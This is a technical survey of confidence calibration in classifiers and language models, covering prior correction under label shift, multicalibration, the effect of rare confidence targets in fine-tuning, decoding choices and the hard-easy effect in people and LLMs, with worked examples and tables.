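In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derive the rule for any number of classes and test it on artificial data in which only the class shares changed. A neural network trained on two equally common classes classified 90.1 percent of cases correctly when one class made up 10 percent of the test set. Correcting its probabilities with the true shares raised its accuracy to 94.0 percent. They also give a way to estimate the new shares without labels.

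In the two-family example, the correction multiplies all odds by (0.66/0.34) / (0.17/0.83), or about 9.48, which adds 2.25 to the log-odds. The length predictor's probability of 0.315 has odds of 0.461. The correction raises these odds to 4.37, a probability of 0.814, and raises the predictor's other probability from 0.119 to 0.561. Both corrected values are too high, since the true shares are 0.759 and 0.45, but calibration error still falls from 0.41 to about 0.07.

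The correction overshoots because the mix of families changed, which changed the distribution of confidence among right answers and among wrong ones. Under a strict label shift, both distributions would stay the same.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that are to short questions | 48% | 78% |
| Wrong answers that are to short questions | 21% | 48% |
| How strongly "short" indicates a right answer (ratio) | 2.25 | 1.62 |
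| How strongly "long" indicates a right answer (ratio) | 0.66 | 0.42 |

In training, 98 percent of the wrong answers come from family A, whose questions are mostly long. On the test set, 47 percent of the wrong answers come from family B, whose questions are mostly short, so a short question is weaker evidence of a right answer than it was in training. A long question is now stronger evidence of a wrong answer. Prior correction keeps the likelihood ratios from training, which are too high for both short and long questions.

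Van Amsterdam calls this structure a fork, in which a third variable influences both the input and the outcome. One of his examples is predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, where the third variable would be smoking. Here, the third variable is the question's family, which determines both how long the question tends to be and how likely the model is to answer it correctly. When the third variable changes, the chance of the outcome given the input changes, so the uncorrected predictor does not stay calibrated. The distribution of the input given the outcome also changes, so prior correction is not exact.

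King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warn of the same mistake in data collection. Suppose a researcher compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of healthy people. The two groups differ in their inclination to seek medical care as well as in having cancer, and correcting for the share of cancer cases does not remove the difference in inclination. Similarly, a test set with more questions from B contains different questions as well as more right answers.

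Bayes' rule gives the exact answer if the researcher applies it to the family instead of to correctness, because the share of short questions within each family has not changed. The odds of B rise from 1/9 to 4, a factor of 36. For a short question, this raises the probability of B from 0.308 to 0.941, and confidence becomes 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.941 = 0.759. For a long question, the probability of B becomes 0.5, and confidence becomes 0.45. Both confidences equal the true share of correct answers. The researcher must know the new mix of families to make this correction. With two families of known accuracy, the researcher can calculate the mix from the base rate, but with three or more, many mixes give the same base rate.

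Prior correction can also make calibration worse. Applied to the family predictor, it changes 0.1 to 0.51 and 0.8 to 0.97, raising calibration error from 0 to 0.22. The corrected values would be right if the questions in family A had become easier, so that the model now got 51 percent of them right. Strict label shift implies this change in difficulty, but a change in the mix of families does not.

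Both kinds of shift can raise the base rate from 0.17 to 0.66, with different consequences.

| Predictor | Mix changes: error before correction | Mix changes: error after correction | Strict label shift: error before correction | Strict label shift: error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family predictor | 0 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Length predictor | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Constant baseline | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

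The errors before correction under strict label shift follow from a formula that Yang and colleagues derive. Let μ₁ be mean confidence in right answers and μ₀ mean confidence in wrong ones, both fixed. At accuracy a, mean confidence is aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀, and so

signed gap = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

Each extra point of accuracy lowers the signed gap by 1 − μ₁ + μ₀ points. For the family predictor, μ₁ is 0.43 and μ₀ is 0.12, so a rise of 0.49 in accuracy lowers the gap by 0.34. The gap stays the same only for a predictor that gives every right answer confidence 1 and every wrong answer confidence 0. Under strict label shift, then, even a predictor whose confidence matched every question's chance of success in training becomes miscalibrated, because the shift changes those chances.

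Strict label shift arises in practice when researchers select answers by correctness. If they discard wrong answers at random until half of the training set is right, prior correction exactly undoes the selection. Strict label shift is a less natural description of a move from hard tasks to easy ones. Van Amsterdam notes that even in medicine, where prior correction is standard, the error rates of diagnostic tests among sick and healthy people vary with how common the disease is, which is called the spectrum effect.

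Tasche shows that AUROC must stay the same under strict label shift, so a change in AUROC rules that kind of shift out. This check is only partial, because AUROC can also stay nearly the same when the mix changes. The length predictor's AUROC rises only from 0.63 to 0.65, a difference that could not be detected reliably with a small test set.

Under strict label shift, the mean of the corrected confidences would equal the new base rate of 0.66. The length predictor's mean is 0.73, which is another sign that the shift is not strict label shift. The researcher could choose a correction that gives a mean of 0.66, but Tasche points out that many corrections do, and the base rate alone does not show which is better. For example, multiplying both confidences by 2.61 leaves an error of 0.09, slightly worse than prior correction, while adding 1.88 to the log-odds instead of 2.25 leaves an error of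 0.01.

### What an accuracy gap can show

Researchers often know a model's accuracy on the fine-tuning and evaluation tasks before they know much about its calibration. They can learn something about calibration error from the difference between the two accuracies, but only if they also know the model's mean confidence.

Calibration error is always at least as large as the absolute signed gap. Writing w for the share of answers in each bin,

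calibration error = Σ w × |mean confidence − accuracy| ≥ |Σ w × (mean confidence − accuracy)| = |signed gap|

The inequality holds because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the second sum but not in the first. The two sides are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions. For the length predictor, confidence is too low in both bins, so both sides are 0.41.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove the inequality without bins and derive a bound from it. If mean confidence equalled accuracy in training, then

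test calibration error ≥ |change in accuracy| − |change in mean confidence|

In the two-family example, accuracy rises by 0.49 for every predictor. The family predictor's mean confidence also rises by 0.49, so its bound is 0. The constant baseline's mean confidence stays the same, so its bound is 0.49. The length predictor's mean confidence rises from 0.17 to 0.25 because the test set has more short questions, so its bound is 0.41. Each bound equals the predictor's actual error.

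A second example from Afrin and Shihab shows that the bound can also be far too low. A predictor gives half of its answers confidence 1/4 and the other half 3/4. It is perfectly calibrated in training, so its accuracy there is 1/2. On each of two sets of test tasks, its confidences have the same distribution as in training.

- On one, answers with confidence 1/4 are right a quarter of the time and answers with confidence 3/4 are right three quarters of the time. Calibration error is 0.
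- On the other, the relationship is reversed, and answers with confidence 1/4 are right three quarters of the time. Every confidence is off by 1/2, so calibration error is 1/2.

Accuracy is 1/2 on both, as in training. The accuracy gap and the signed gap are zero in each case, but one predictor is perfectly calibrated and the other is badly miscalibrated.

A large change in accuracy can also occur with or without miscalibration. The family predictor has no calibration error when accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.66 because the test set contains more questions from B. If the mix instead stays at 90 percent A and a calculator raises the model's accuracy on A from 0.1 to 0.644, overall accuracy also rises to 0.66. But the predictor still outputs 0.1 for every question from A, so its calibration error is 0.9 × 0.544, or 0.49. Here the signed gap does reveal the problem, because mean confidence is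 still 0.17.

An accuracy gap is therefore a reason to check calibration, but Afrin and Shihab found it to be only a weak warning sign when they audited language models that grade other models' answers.

### Calibration within every family

A predictor does not need to know every question's chance of success to survive a change of mix. It is enough to be calibrated within each family. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced this property under the name multicalibration. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is calibrated on each of them:

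P(right | confidence = v, group g) = v, for every confidence v and every group g

The motivation for multicalibration was fairness. A bank could predict that everyone in a poor district has the district's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated for the district as a whole but much too low for the residents who were likely to repay. Multicalibration prevents this if those residents form one of the groups for which it requires calibration.

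The protection against a change of mix takes one step to prove. Suppose the families do not overlap, and only their shares change. Among test answers with confidence v, the share that is right is an average over the families, weighted by the new mix:

P_test(right | v) = Σ P_test(family k | v) × P(right | v, family k) = Σ P_test(family k | v) × v = v

The weights sum to 1, so they have no effect on the result. The length predictor fails this test because its confidence on short questions from A is 0.315, but the fraction it answers correctly is 0.1.

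Family accuracy, the training target in the GPT-3 experiment, fits this definition. A model that reproduced its targets exactly would be calibrated on all 109 Add-subtract families and would stay calibrated on any new mix of them.

A predictor that lacks this property can often acquire it after training. Fedorova and colleagues describe a common procedure:

1. Sort the answers into cells by group and confidence.
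2. For each cell, multiply its share of the data by the squared difference between confidence and accuracy.
3. In the cell with the largest product, replace the confidence with the accuracy.
4. Repeat until the remaining errors are small.

With A and B as the groups, the procedure first corrects the length predictor's confidence on short questions from B. These questions make up 8 percent of the training set and their confidence is 0.485 too low, so their share times the square of that gap is 0.019. Raising their confidence to 0.8 lowers the Brier score by that amount. After the procedure corrects the other three cells, every question from A has confidence 0.1 and every question from B has 0.8. The Brier score has fallen by 0.037 in total, which is the length predictor's entire grouping loss.

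This works only if someone can tell which family each new question belongs to. If length is the only information available, any adjustment will give two short questions the same confidence, even if they come from different families.

The groups must also match the way the mix changes. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), building on earlier work by Kim and others, state the condition in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*. A group here can be any function that assigns each input a weight. A multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated on the new data as a whole if the groups include the ratio of each input's frequency in the new data to its frequency in the old. In the two-family example, that ratio is 0.2/0.9 for every question from A and 0.8/0.1 for every question from B, so the two families are enough. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends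 the result to groups that only approximate the ratio, with a guarantee that depends on how close the approximation is.

A model that is calibrated on a family of questions as a whole can become miscalibrated when the mix of questions within the family changes. Suppose the model always answers half the questions in family B correctly and answers the other half correctly 60 percent of the time. If its confidence is 0.8 on every question, it is calibrated on B as a whole. On a test set that contains only the harder questions, its confidence is 0.2 too high.

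Calibrating within finer groups reduces this risk but requires more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of labelled examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but steeply as the smallest group shrinks. Calibrating within every possible group would amount to knowing each question's chance of success.

The choice of groups therefore matters, and grouping by subject may not be best. Fedorova and colleagues first calibrated confidence in answers from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B within topics on four question-answering benchmarks. They then added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. This reduced the Brier score by a further 4.5 to 15 percent. Calibrating on the reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics. Signs of difficulty in the reasoning could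 therefore be useful when the topics change. However, these gains were on held-out questions from the same benchmarks, so they do not measure how well the method works under a shift.

Multicalibration does not guarantee calibration on task families that were absent from training, and all the Multi-answer families were absent in the GPT-3 experiment. The numbers model could be calibrated on them only if its signs of difficulty corresponded to the same accuracy there as in addition and subtraction.

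It also does not help when the chance of success on a given question changes, as in the calculator example. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to some changes of this kind by defining groups on inputs and outcomes together. These groups must capture how the relationship between inputs and outcomes may change, which requires data from several settings or an assumption about the new setting. The groups also cannot be arbitrarily rich, because if one of them is the outcome itself, only a predictor whose output always equals the outcome can be multicalibrated.

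Afrin and Shihab prove that unlabelled test questions alone cannot guarantee calibration on new tasks. Suppose all the test questions look identical to the predictor, and the model gets a quarter of them right in one world and three quarters right in another. The training data and the unlabelled questions are the same in both worlds, so any method must produce the same confidence in both. That confidence is at least 1/4 away from the model's accuracy in at least one of them. Guaranteeing calibration therefore requires either labelled answers from the new tasks or an assumption about what has stayed the same.

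## Confidence values that are missing from the training data

The predictors in the two-family example could output any probability, and they failed only when they could not tell easy questions from hard ones. A model that writes its confidence as text can also fail at the output stage. It may recognise that a question is easy and still rarely write "90 percent", because numbers that high were uncommon in its training targets.

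### How the output format matters

A model writes a percentage as a sequence of tokens, and ordinary fine-tuning applies cross-entropy loss to those tokens. Each training example raises the score of its target number and lowers the scores of the other numbers in proportion to the probability the model currently gives them. If 96 is never a target, every example directly lowers its score, which can rise only indirectly, through weights that the numbers share. The loss also ignores how far the other numbers are from the target. If two models give a target of 90 the same probability, they get the same loss even if one puts its remaining probability on 89 and the other on 12.

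Numbers that are rare but present face a handicap that Bayes' rule makes exact. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, write it as

P_train(value | question) ∝ P_balanced(value | question) × P_train(value)

where P_balanced is the probability the value would have if all values were equally common in training. Suppose the training set has twenty targets of 20 percent for every target of 90 percent, and a question has features that are five times as common among the 90 percent questions. The odds of 90 against 20 are then 5 to 20, so the model gives "90" a probability of 0.2 and writes "20". Had the two targets been equally common, "90" would have had a probability of 0.83. To write "90" after the unbalanced training, the model needs evidence stronger than 20 to 1.

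Training a model to state its confidence in a few set phrases groups nearby targets together. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability scale into five equal ranges and trains a model to write a phrase for each, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". Every target from 80 to 100 percent is then an example of "very high confidence", so a few easy task families may be enough to teach that phrase. However, the phrases are less precise than percentages. If each phrase stands for the middle of its range, the model cannot express confidence above 90 percent or below 10 percent.

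A predictor with a continuous output, such as a probe fitted by squared error, does not learn each confidence value separately, so training on a target of 85 also helps it predict 90. For questions that look alike, it predicts the average target, which in the example above is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. This is still far below the 0.78 that balanced training would give, but the predictor can in principle output any value.

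Training on outcomes is not enough to calibrate the confidence numbers a model writes, because token cross-entropy would teach it to write only 0 and 100. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a loss that depends on the distance between each number and the outcome. *RELISH* (2026) describes a similar method for numerical predictions in general, which trains on the squared error of the average over the number tokens.

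### Regression with rare targets

*Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2021) compared a network that sorts pictures into 100 categories with one that estimates people's ages from photographs. Both training sets had the same numbers of examples per label. The correlation between a label's frequency and its test error was −0.76 for the categories but only −0.47 for the ages, because a network can learn about a rare age from neighbouring ones. Numbers written as tokens and trained with cross-entropy are more like the categories than the ages.

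Training data at neighbouring values only partly makes up for missing values. When Yang, Zha and colleagues removed all examples of some ages from the training data, the average error in predicted age was 9.3 years for ages that still had data, 16.1 years for ages in the gaps between them, and 18.2 years for ages beyond the range of the data. The last case applies to a model trained mostly on low accuracies and then evaluated on high ones.

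A model can also fail to recognize inputs whose labels are rare in its training data. In the same study, the network's internal features for children under seven closely resembled its features for 30-year-olds, who were among the most common in the data. So if a language model never states high confidence, the problem may be that it hasn't learned to recognize easy questions, rather than how it words its answers.

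Kowatsch, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalance in Regression Datasets*, trained a small network on artificial data with targets near 0 or near 1. With equal numbers of each, the average error on targets near 1 was 0.09. With the same number of targets near 1 but twenty times as many near 0, it was 0.90, so the network was predicting roughly 0 for most of the targets near 1. The overall error hid this failure because it fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The network minimised absolute error, which favours the median target, and the result should be milder with squared error, which favours the mean.

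### Numbers against words in the GPT-3 experiment

Lin and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned GPT-3 could write only percentages that had been training targets, which would explain why its calibration curves were not smooth. Multiply-divide has 71 families, so it could supply at most 71 different percentages, few of them above 50. There were also few examples of each percentage. The original run on Add-subtract used roughly 2,700 examples, or about 25 per family.

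The version of the model that answered in words used five names (john, sam, matt, dan and tom), each standing for a fifth of the probability scale. The model had to learn from the examples alone which name meant high confidence. Lin and colleagues also tried ordered words such as "low" and "high", but the names worked very slightly better.

These are the scores on Multi-answer after training on each of the other two groups.

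| Confidence source | Calibration error: Add-subtract | Calibration error: Multiply-divide | Rise | Brier: Add-subtract | Brier: Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 16.4 | 40.7 | 24.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 |
| Words | 24.0 | 30.2 | 6.2 | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Indirect logit | 38.4 | 49.9 | 11.5 | 33.7 | 43.9 |
| Constant baseline | 31.1 | 39.5 | 8.4 | 34.1 | 40.1 |

The words model's error rose by less than the accuracy gap did, while the numbers model's error rose by three times as much. Since GPT-3's accuracy on Multi-answer was about 57 percent, the words model's mean confidence after the swap was at least 27 percent, some 9 points above the average accuracy in its training set. The numbers model may not have raised its confidence at all. Both models were trained on the same questions, so a difference in accuracy or content between the groups cannot alone explain why the words model's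 error rose so much less. Numbers missing from the training data can explain it, because the few families with accuracy above 50 percent would have been spread thinly over the numbers but grouped under two or three words.

Another possible explanation is that the lowest name counted as 10 percent, so a question that the numbers model rated at 1 percent would get 10 from the words model. On a test set where confidence is too low, that alone can improve calibration by several points. The odd result may also be the 16.4 rather than the 40.7. The words model had the lower calibration error in the other three pairings of training and test group: 10.6 against 19.0 from Add-subtract to Multiply-divide, 6.8 against 9.9 in the opposite direction, and 30.2 against 40.7 here. If the numbers model had a lucky first run on Multi-answer, much of the 24-point rise would disappear on repetition. One run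 per condition is too few to distinguish a real effect of the format from luck.

Missing tokens cannot fully explain the miscalibration, because the indirect logit could take any value between 0 and 1 and still had the largest error after the swap.

### Greedy and expected-value decoding

If a model gives some probability to high numbers but never ranks them first, expected-value decoding should recover part of the lost confidence. It averages the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, whereas greedy decoding writes the most probable token at each step. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that the average is the best choice under squared error, and that the most probable value is best only when just exact matches count. In one of their examples, a model predicting a product rating gives one star a probability of 0.3, three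 stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4. Greedy decoding outputs five, and expected-value decoding outputs 3.2.

Lin and colleagues tried both methods on the models trained on Add-subtract. These are the calibration errors.

| Output | Multi-answer: greedy | Multi-answer: expected value | Multiply-divide: greedy | Multiply-divide: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 16.4 | 14.6 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
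| Words | 24.0 | 21.7 | 10.6 | 13.3 |

Averaging helped by about two points on Multi-answer, where the models were underconfident. Most of the underconfidence remained, so it did not come mainly from high values being slightly less probable than lower ones. But Add-subtract did contain some high targets, so the run on Multiply-divide would be a more informative test. The paper gives only greedy results for that run. Even there, averaging could not help if training had driven the probability of high numbers close to zero.

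### Which values newer models use

Language models state a narrow range of confidence values even without confidence training. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence when judging whether film reviews were positive. The model used only eight values across the dataset, all 60 percent or higher, and gave exactly 95 percent more than half the time. Averaging over digit probabilities raised the number of distinct values to 630. But across four datasets, this change reduced calibration error only from 0.235 to 0.234, since having more values helps little if they all lie in the wrong part of the scale.

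Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied the opposite of the GPT-3 case, in which low confidence values are missing. Three open-weight reasoning models gave confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their responses to mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning did not remove the pattern in Qwen3-8B. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

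Wang and colleagues trace this to the fact that, in reinforcement learning, the model learns only from the confidence values it writes. They prove that the training signal for a value is at most proportional to the probability of writing it. A value that the model writes once in a thousand responses therefore gets almost no reinforcement, even when it would be correct. Never using the correct value raises the expected Brier score above its minimum by at least the squared distance between the true chance of success and the nearest value the model uses. For example, if a model has a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly but never states a confidence above 0.5, its expected score is at least 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, compared with a minimum of 0.09.

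One remedy is to add a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, with 349 examples for each of 100 confidence values. This was tested with several formats, and the calibration errors on eight benchmarks outside mathematics show a reversal.

| Format | Reinforcement learning only | With balanced fine-tuning first |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in steps of 0.01 | 32.8 | 18.2 |
| Three words (low, medium, high) | 24.1 | 20.3 |

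Confidence expressed in words did better than fine-grained numbers when the model's confidence values were concentrated, but the numbers did better once all values had occurred in training. This fits the GPT-3 results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of missing values either. Counting "high" as 0.75 automatically limits the error of an overconfident model, and the extra training also improved the model's confidence estimates in general. Wang and colleagues also report that balancing the targets widened the range of values but left calibration about the same.

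### Measuring coverage

A simple measure shows, before anyone trains a model, whether missing confidence values could be a problem. It is the share of test families whose accuracy lies in a thin range, meaning a range of the accuracy scale that holds under 5 percent of the training targets.

| Accuracy range | Share of training targets | Test families |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 62% | 2 |
| 20–40% | 22% | 2 |
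| 40–60% | 10% | 3 |
| 60–80% | 4% | 5 |
| 80–100% | 2% | 4 |

The top two ranges are thin and contain 9 of the 16 test families, so 56 percent of the families lack coverage. The 5 percent threshold is arbitrary and makes sense only when the ranges are fairly wide, since each of 20 equal ranges would hold just 5 percent of the targets even if they were spread evenly. The number of examples also matters. Yang, Zha and colleagues class a target value as "few-shot" if it has under 20 training examples, and 5 percent of a small dataset may be fewer than that.

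Training sets with the same base rate can cover different confidence values. For example, a base rate of 0.26 can come from a mixture of targets at 0.1 and 0.9 or from targets that are all 0.26, but only the mixture gives the model examples of high confidence.

### A ceiling or a constant shift

Missing confidence values and a changed base rate both cause underconfidence on easier tasks, but they affect different answers. Under strict label shift, a new base rate makes confidence too low by the same amount in log-odds at every level. If missing values are the cause, confidence is accurate up to some ceiling, and the model gives that ceiling value to all easier questions.

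The table compares two cases for a model that was calibrated in training. In the first, the base rate rises from 18 to 58 percent, a shift of 1.84 in log-odds, which is roughly the change from Multiply-divide to Multi-answer. In the second, the model cannot state a confidence above 50 percent, and it correctly answers 80 percent of the questions for which it states 50 percent.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy after a base-rate change | Accuracy with a ceiling at 50% |
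|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 10% |
| 30% | 73% | 30% |
| 50% | 86% | 80% |
| 70% | 94% | no answers |
| 90% | 98% | no answers |

Prior correction fully fixes the first case. In the second, it would raise the 10 percent confidence, which was already accurate, to 41 percent, and it could not separate the questions tied at 50 percent. Those ties also lower AUROC, while a constant shift does not change it. The ceiling is likely to be less sharp in real models, because a model may still give a rare value on the easiest questions and both errors can occur together.

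A pile-up at the top does not prove that values are missing from the training data, though. The length predictor from the two-family example never went above 0.315, even on questions with an 80 percent chance of success, because it could not identify them. The two cases can be separated by checking whether the model still distinguishes easier questions from harder ones among the answers at its ceiling. If it does, the probability it gives to higher numbers, or the output of a probe on its activations, should be greater for the easier questions. The length predictor would show no such difference.

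## Overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones

Language models tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, even without confidence training. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. So if a model trained on hard tasks is underconfident on easy ones, the training set may not be the cause.

### Response cutoffs that stay fixed

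In the usual experiment, a person picks one of two answers to a general-knowledge question and gives a confidence between 50 percent (a guess) and 100 percent. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on question sets they got right less than about 75 percent of the time, and underconfident on easier sets. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) credits them with drawing attention to this effect.

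Ferrell and McGoey proposed an explanation in 1980, and Ferrell (1995) illustrates it with numbers in *A model for realism of confidence judgments*. In their model, a person comparing two answers senses how much stronger the case for one of them is, chooses that answer, and uses fixed cutoffs to turn that difference into a confidence. In Ferrell's example, cutoffs at 0.35, 0.57, 0.74, 0.98 and 1.2 separate confidences of 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent.

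The evidence for the right answer is normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 1. If its mean is 0.675, it is positive on 75 percent of questions, so accuracy is 75 percent. The evidence favours the right answer with strength between 0.57 and 0.74 on 6.8 percent of questions, and favours the wrong answer equally strongly on 2.8 percent. The person gives 70 percent confidence in both cases and is right in 6.8 / 9.6, or 71 percent, of them.

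The same calculation for harder and easier tests, with the cutoffs unchanged, gives a hard-easy effect.

| Accuracy | Mean confidence | Share right when confidence is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 58% |
| 75% | 77% | 71% |
| 90% | 86% | 84% |

Mean confidence rises on easy tests because strong evidence is more common, but it rises by only 12 points while accuracy rises by 30. Evidence of a given strength x is also more reliable on an easy test, because the odds that it points to the right answer are e^(2μx), where μ, the mean of the distribution, is larger on easy tests. To stay calibrated, the person would have to move the cutoffs whenever the difficulty changed.

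Critics objected that this account only restates the hard-easy effect in the model's terms. Saying that people do not move their cutoffs enough is close to saying that their confidence does not follow difficulty. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, makes a similar point about "insensitivity to difficulty", which researchers diagnose from the same data it is supposed to explain.

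Ferrell's paper, published just before the critics' objection in the same journal, contains two results that partly counter that objection. One comes from an experiment by Keren, in which people judged whether a ring had a gap on its left or right side. Large and small gaps came in random order, so people had no cue for moving their cutoffs. They were right 79 percent of the time on large gaps and 67 percent on small ones, and they shifted towards overconfidence on the small ones. Ferrell estimated the cutoffs separately for the two sizes and found no significant difference, although a comparison of only five pairs could easily miss one.

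For the other result, Ferrell estimated cutoffs from people's answers to randomly chosen questions about pairs of countries. He then combined these cutoffs with the accuracy on a harder set, 63 percent, and predicted the calibration curve for that set quite well. This prediction shows that the cutoffs do more than redescribe the effect, but it doesn't explain why people keep them where they are.

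### Random error

A person can also look miscalibrated when every private estimate is correct but the reported number contains random error. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) modelled this effect in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*. Suppose half of the questions have a 0.6 chance of a right answer and half a 0.8 chance, and each report is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or too low. Every report of 0.9 then comes from a question with a 0.8 chance, which looks like overconfidence, and every report of 0.5 comes from a question with a 0.6 chance, which looks like underconfidence. Yet the average report is right for both kinds of question. When Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies, they found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on whether they grouped the judgments by stated or objective probability.

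Such errors affect the average confidence on a whole test mainly near the ends of the scale. If the true chance is 0.5, an upward error of 0.1 gives a report of 0.6, but a downward error leaves the report at 0.5, the bottom of the scale, so the average report is 0.55. If the true chance is 0.95, the same errors give reports of 0.85 and 1, the top of the scale, so the average is 0.925. Juslin and colleagues estimated that people's errors have a variance of about 0.02, or a standard deviation of 14 points. They calculated that errors of this size alone would produce 6 points of overconfidence at an accuracy of 50 percent and 6 points of underconfidence at 100 percent.

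Luck adds to the effect. Someone with a 75 percent chance on every question, and 75 percent confidence, will look underconfident after getting 80 out of 100 right and overconfident after getting 70. Merkle expresses the hard-easy effect as a negative covariance, across tests, between accuracy d and the signed gap f − d, where f is mean confidence:

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

This is negative whenever mean confidence varies less between tests than accuracy does. Merkle shows that the condition holds for almost any judge on any realistic test, including judges whose confidence is perfect for each question and judges whose confidence is unrelated to the questions. He concludes that finding the effect cannot help researchers choose between explanations.

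His derivation assumes that all the tests draw their questions from the same pool, so a perfect judge shows the effect only by luck. With questions like those in his first example, luck moves accuracy by about 4 points on a test of 100 questions but by less than 1 point on a test of 2,500. Therefore, even if the existence of a hard-easy effect on a large benchmark isn't informative, its size still can be.

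### Tests with unusually hard questions

Dorst (2020) argues in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* that even a perfectly rational person can look miscalibrated if the test is unusual. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident in each of a set of claims, and 80 percent of them are true. If a test maker secretly removes all the true claims, the person is still 80 percent confident in each remaining claim, even though all of them are false.

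Less extreme tests have a weaker effect. Dorst simulated a judge who knows each coin's bias and uses it as her confidence that the coin will land heads. She was calibrated over all the tests. But on tests where 60 percent of the coins landed heads, her mean confidence was 72.7 percent, and on tests where 90 percent did, it was only 77 percent. She could see when a test contained more weakly biased coins than usual, but she could not foresee bad luck. Only about 0.06 percent of the simulated tests had as few as 60 percent heads. Real tests are often that hard, so it is unrealistic to model them as random draws from a balanced pool.

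The way researchers choose questions seems to affect how overconfident people appear. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 results from questions sampled at random from a defined population, such as all the world's countries, with 95 results from questions chosen in other ways. Mean confidence was 73 percent in both groups, but accuracy was 72 percent on the random questions and 64 percent on the others. Overconfidence was therefore 1 point on the random questions and 9 points on the others. Difficulty does not fully explain this difference. Among hard sets matched at 65 percent accuracy, overconfidence was 5 points on random questions and 10 points on the others.

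Juslin and colleagues then corrected 17 of the random-sample results for luck and for errors at the ends of the scale. Each extra point of accuracy lowered the signed gap by 0.63 points before the correction and by 0.20 points afterwards, and the latter figure was not significantly different from zero. Much of the hard-easy effect in people may therefore come from how researchers choose questions and measure accuracy.

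### Language models without confidence training

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on six question sets. They did no fine-tuning and used the prompt to ask each model for its confidence. They report mean confidence of 88 percent and accuracy of 79 percent. An unweighted average of their results for the six sets gives 80 and 73 percent, a similar gap.

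These are the averages over the eleven models for five of the sets.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (judging prewritten answers) | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96% | 91% | −5 |

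The models were overconfident on the three harder sets and underconfident on the two easiest. HaluEval is a special case because the researchers determined its "accuracy" by choosing how many of the prewritten answers would be true.

Accuracy on the logic puzzles also varied greatly between models. Four models got more than 95 percent right, and the other seven averaged 37 percent. Mean confidence was 94 percent in the stronger group and 78 percent in the weaker one. So the two groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence on the same 86 questions.

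In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in twelve models, including some newer ones, on 38 standard and hard tasks. The signed gap was larger on the hard tasks for every model, rising from −0.025 to 0.196 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 0.108 to 0.372 for GPT 5.2 mini. Confidence training does not necessarily remove the problem. Wang and colleagues' model was still 23 to 52 points overconfident on three harder benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

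### Changing only the difficulty

The question sets above differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed their sixth set, LifeEval, to separate difficulty from the other two. A typical question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached, for example that a man has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A smaller margin makes the question harder without changing its subject or format.

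The researchers calculated the true probability for each guess from US Social Security life tables, so luck cannot affect the accuracy scores. Nobody chose the questions based on which ones the models got wrong.

| Margin | Mean confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

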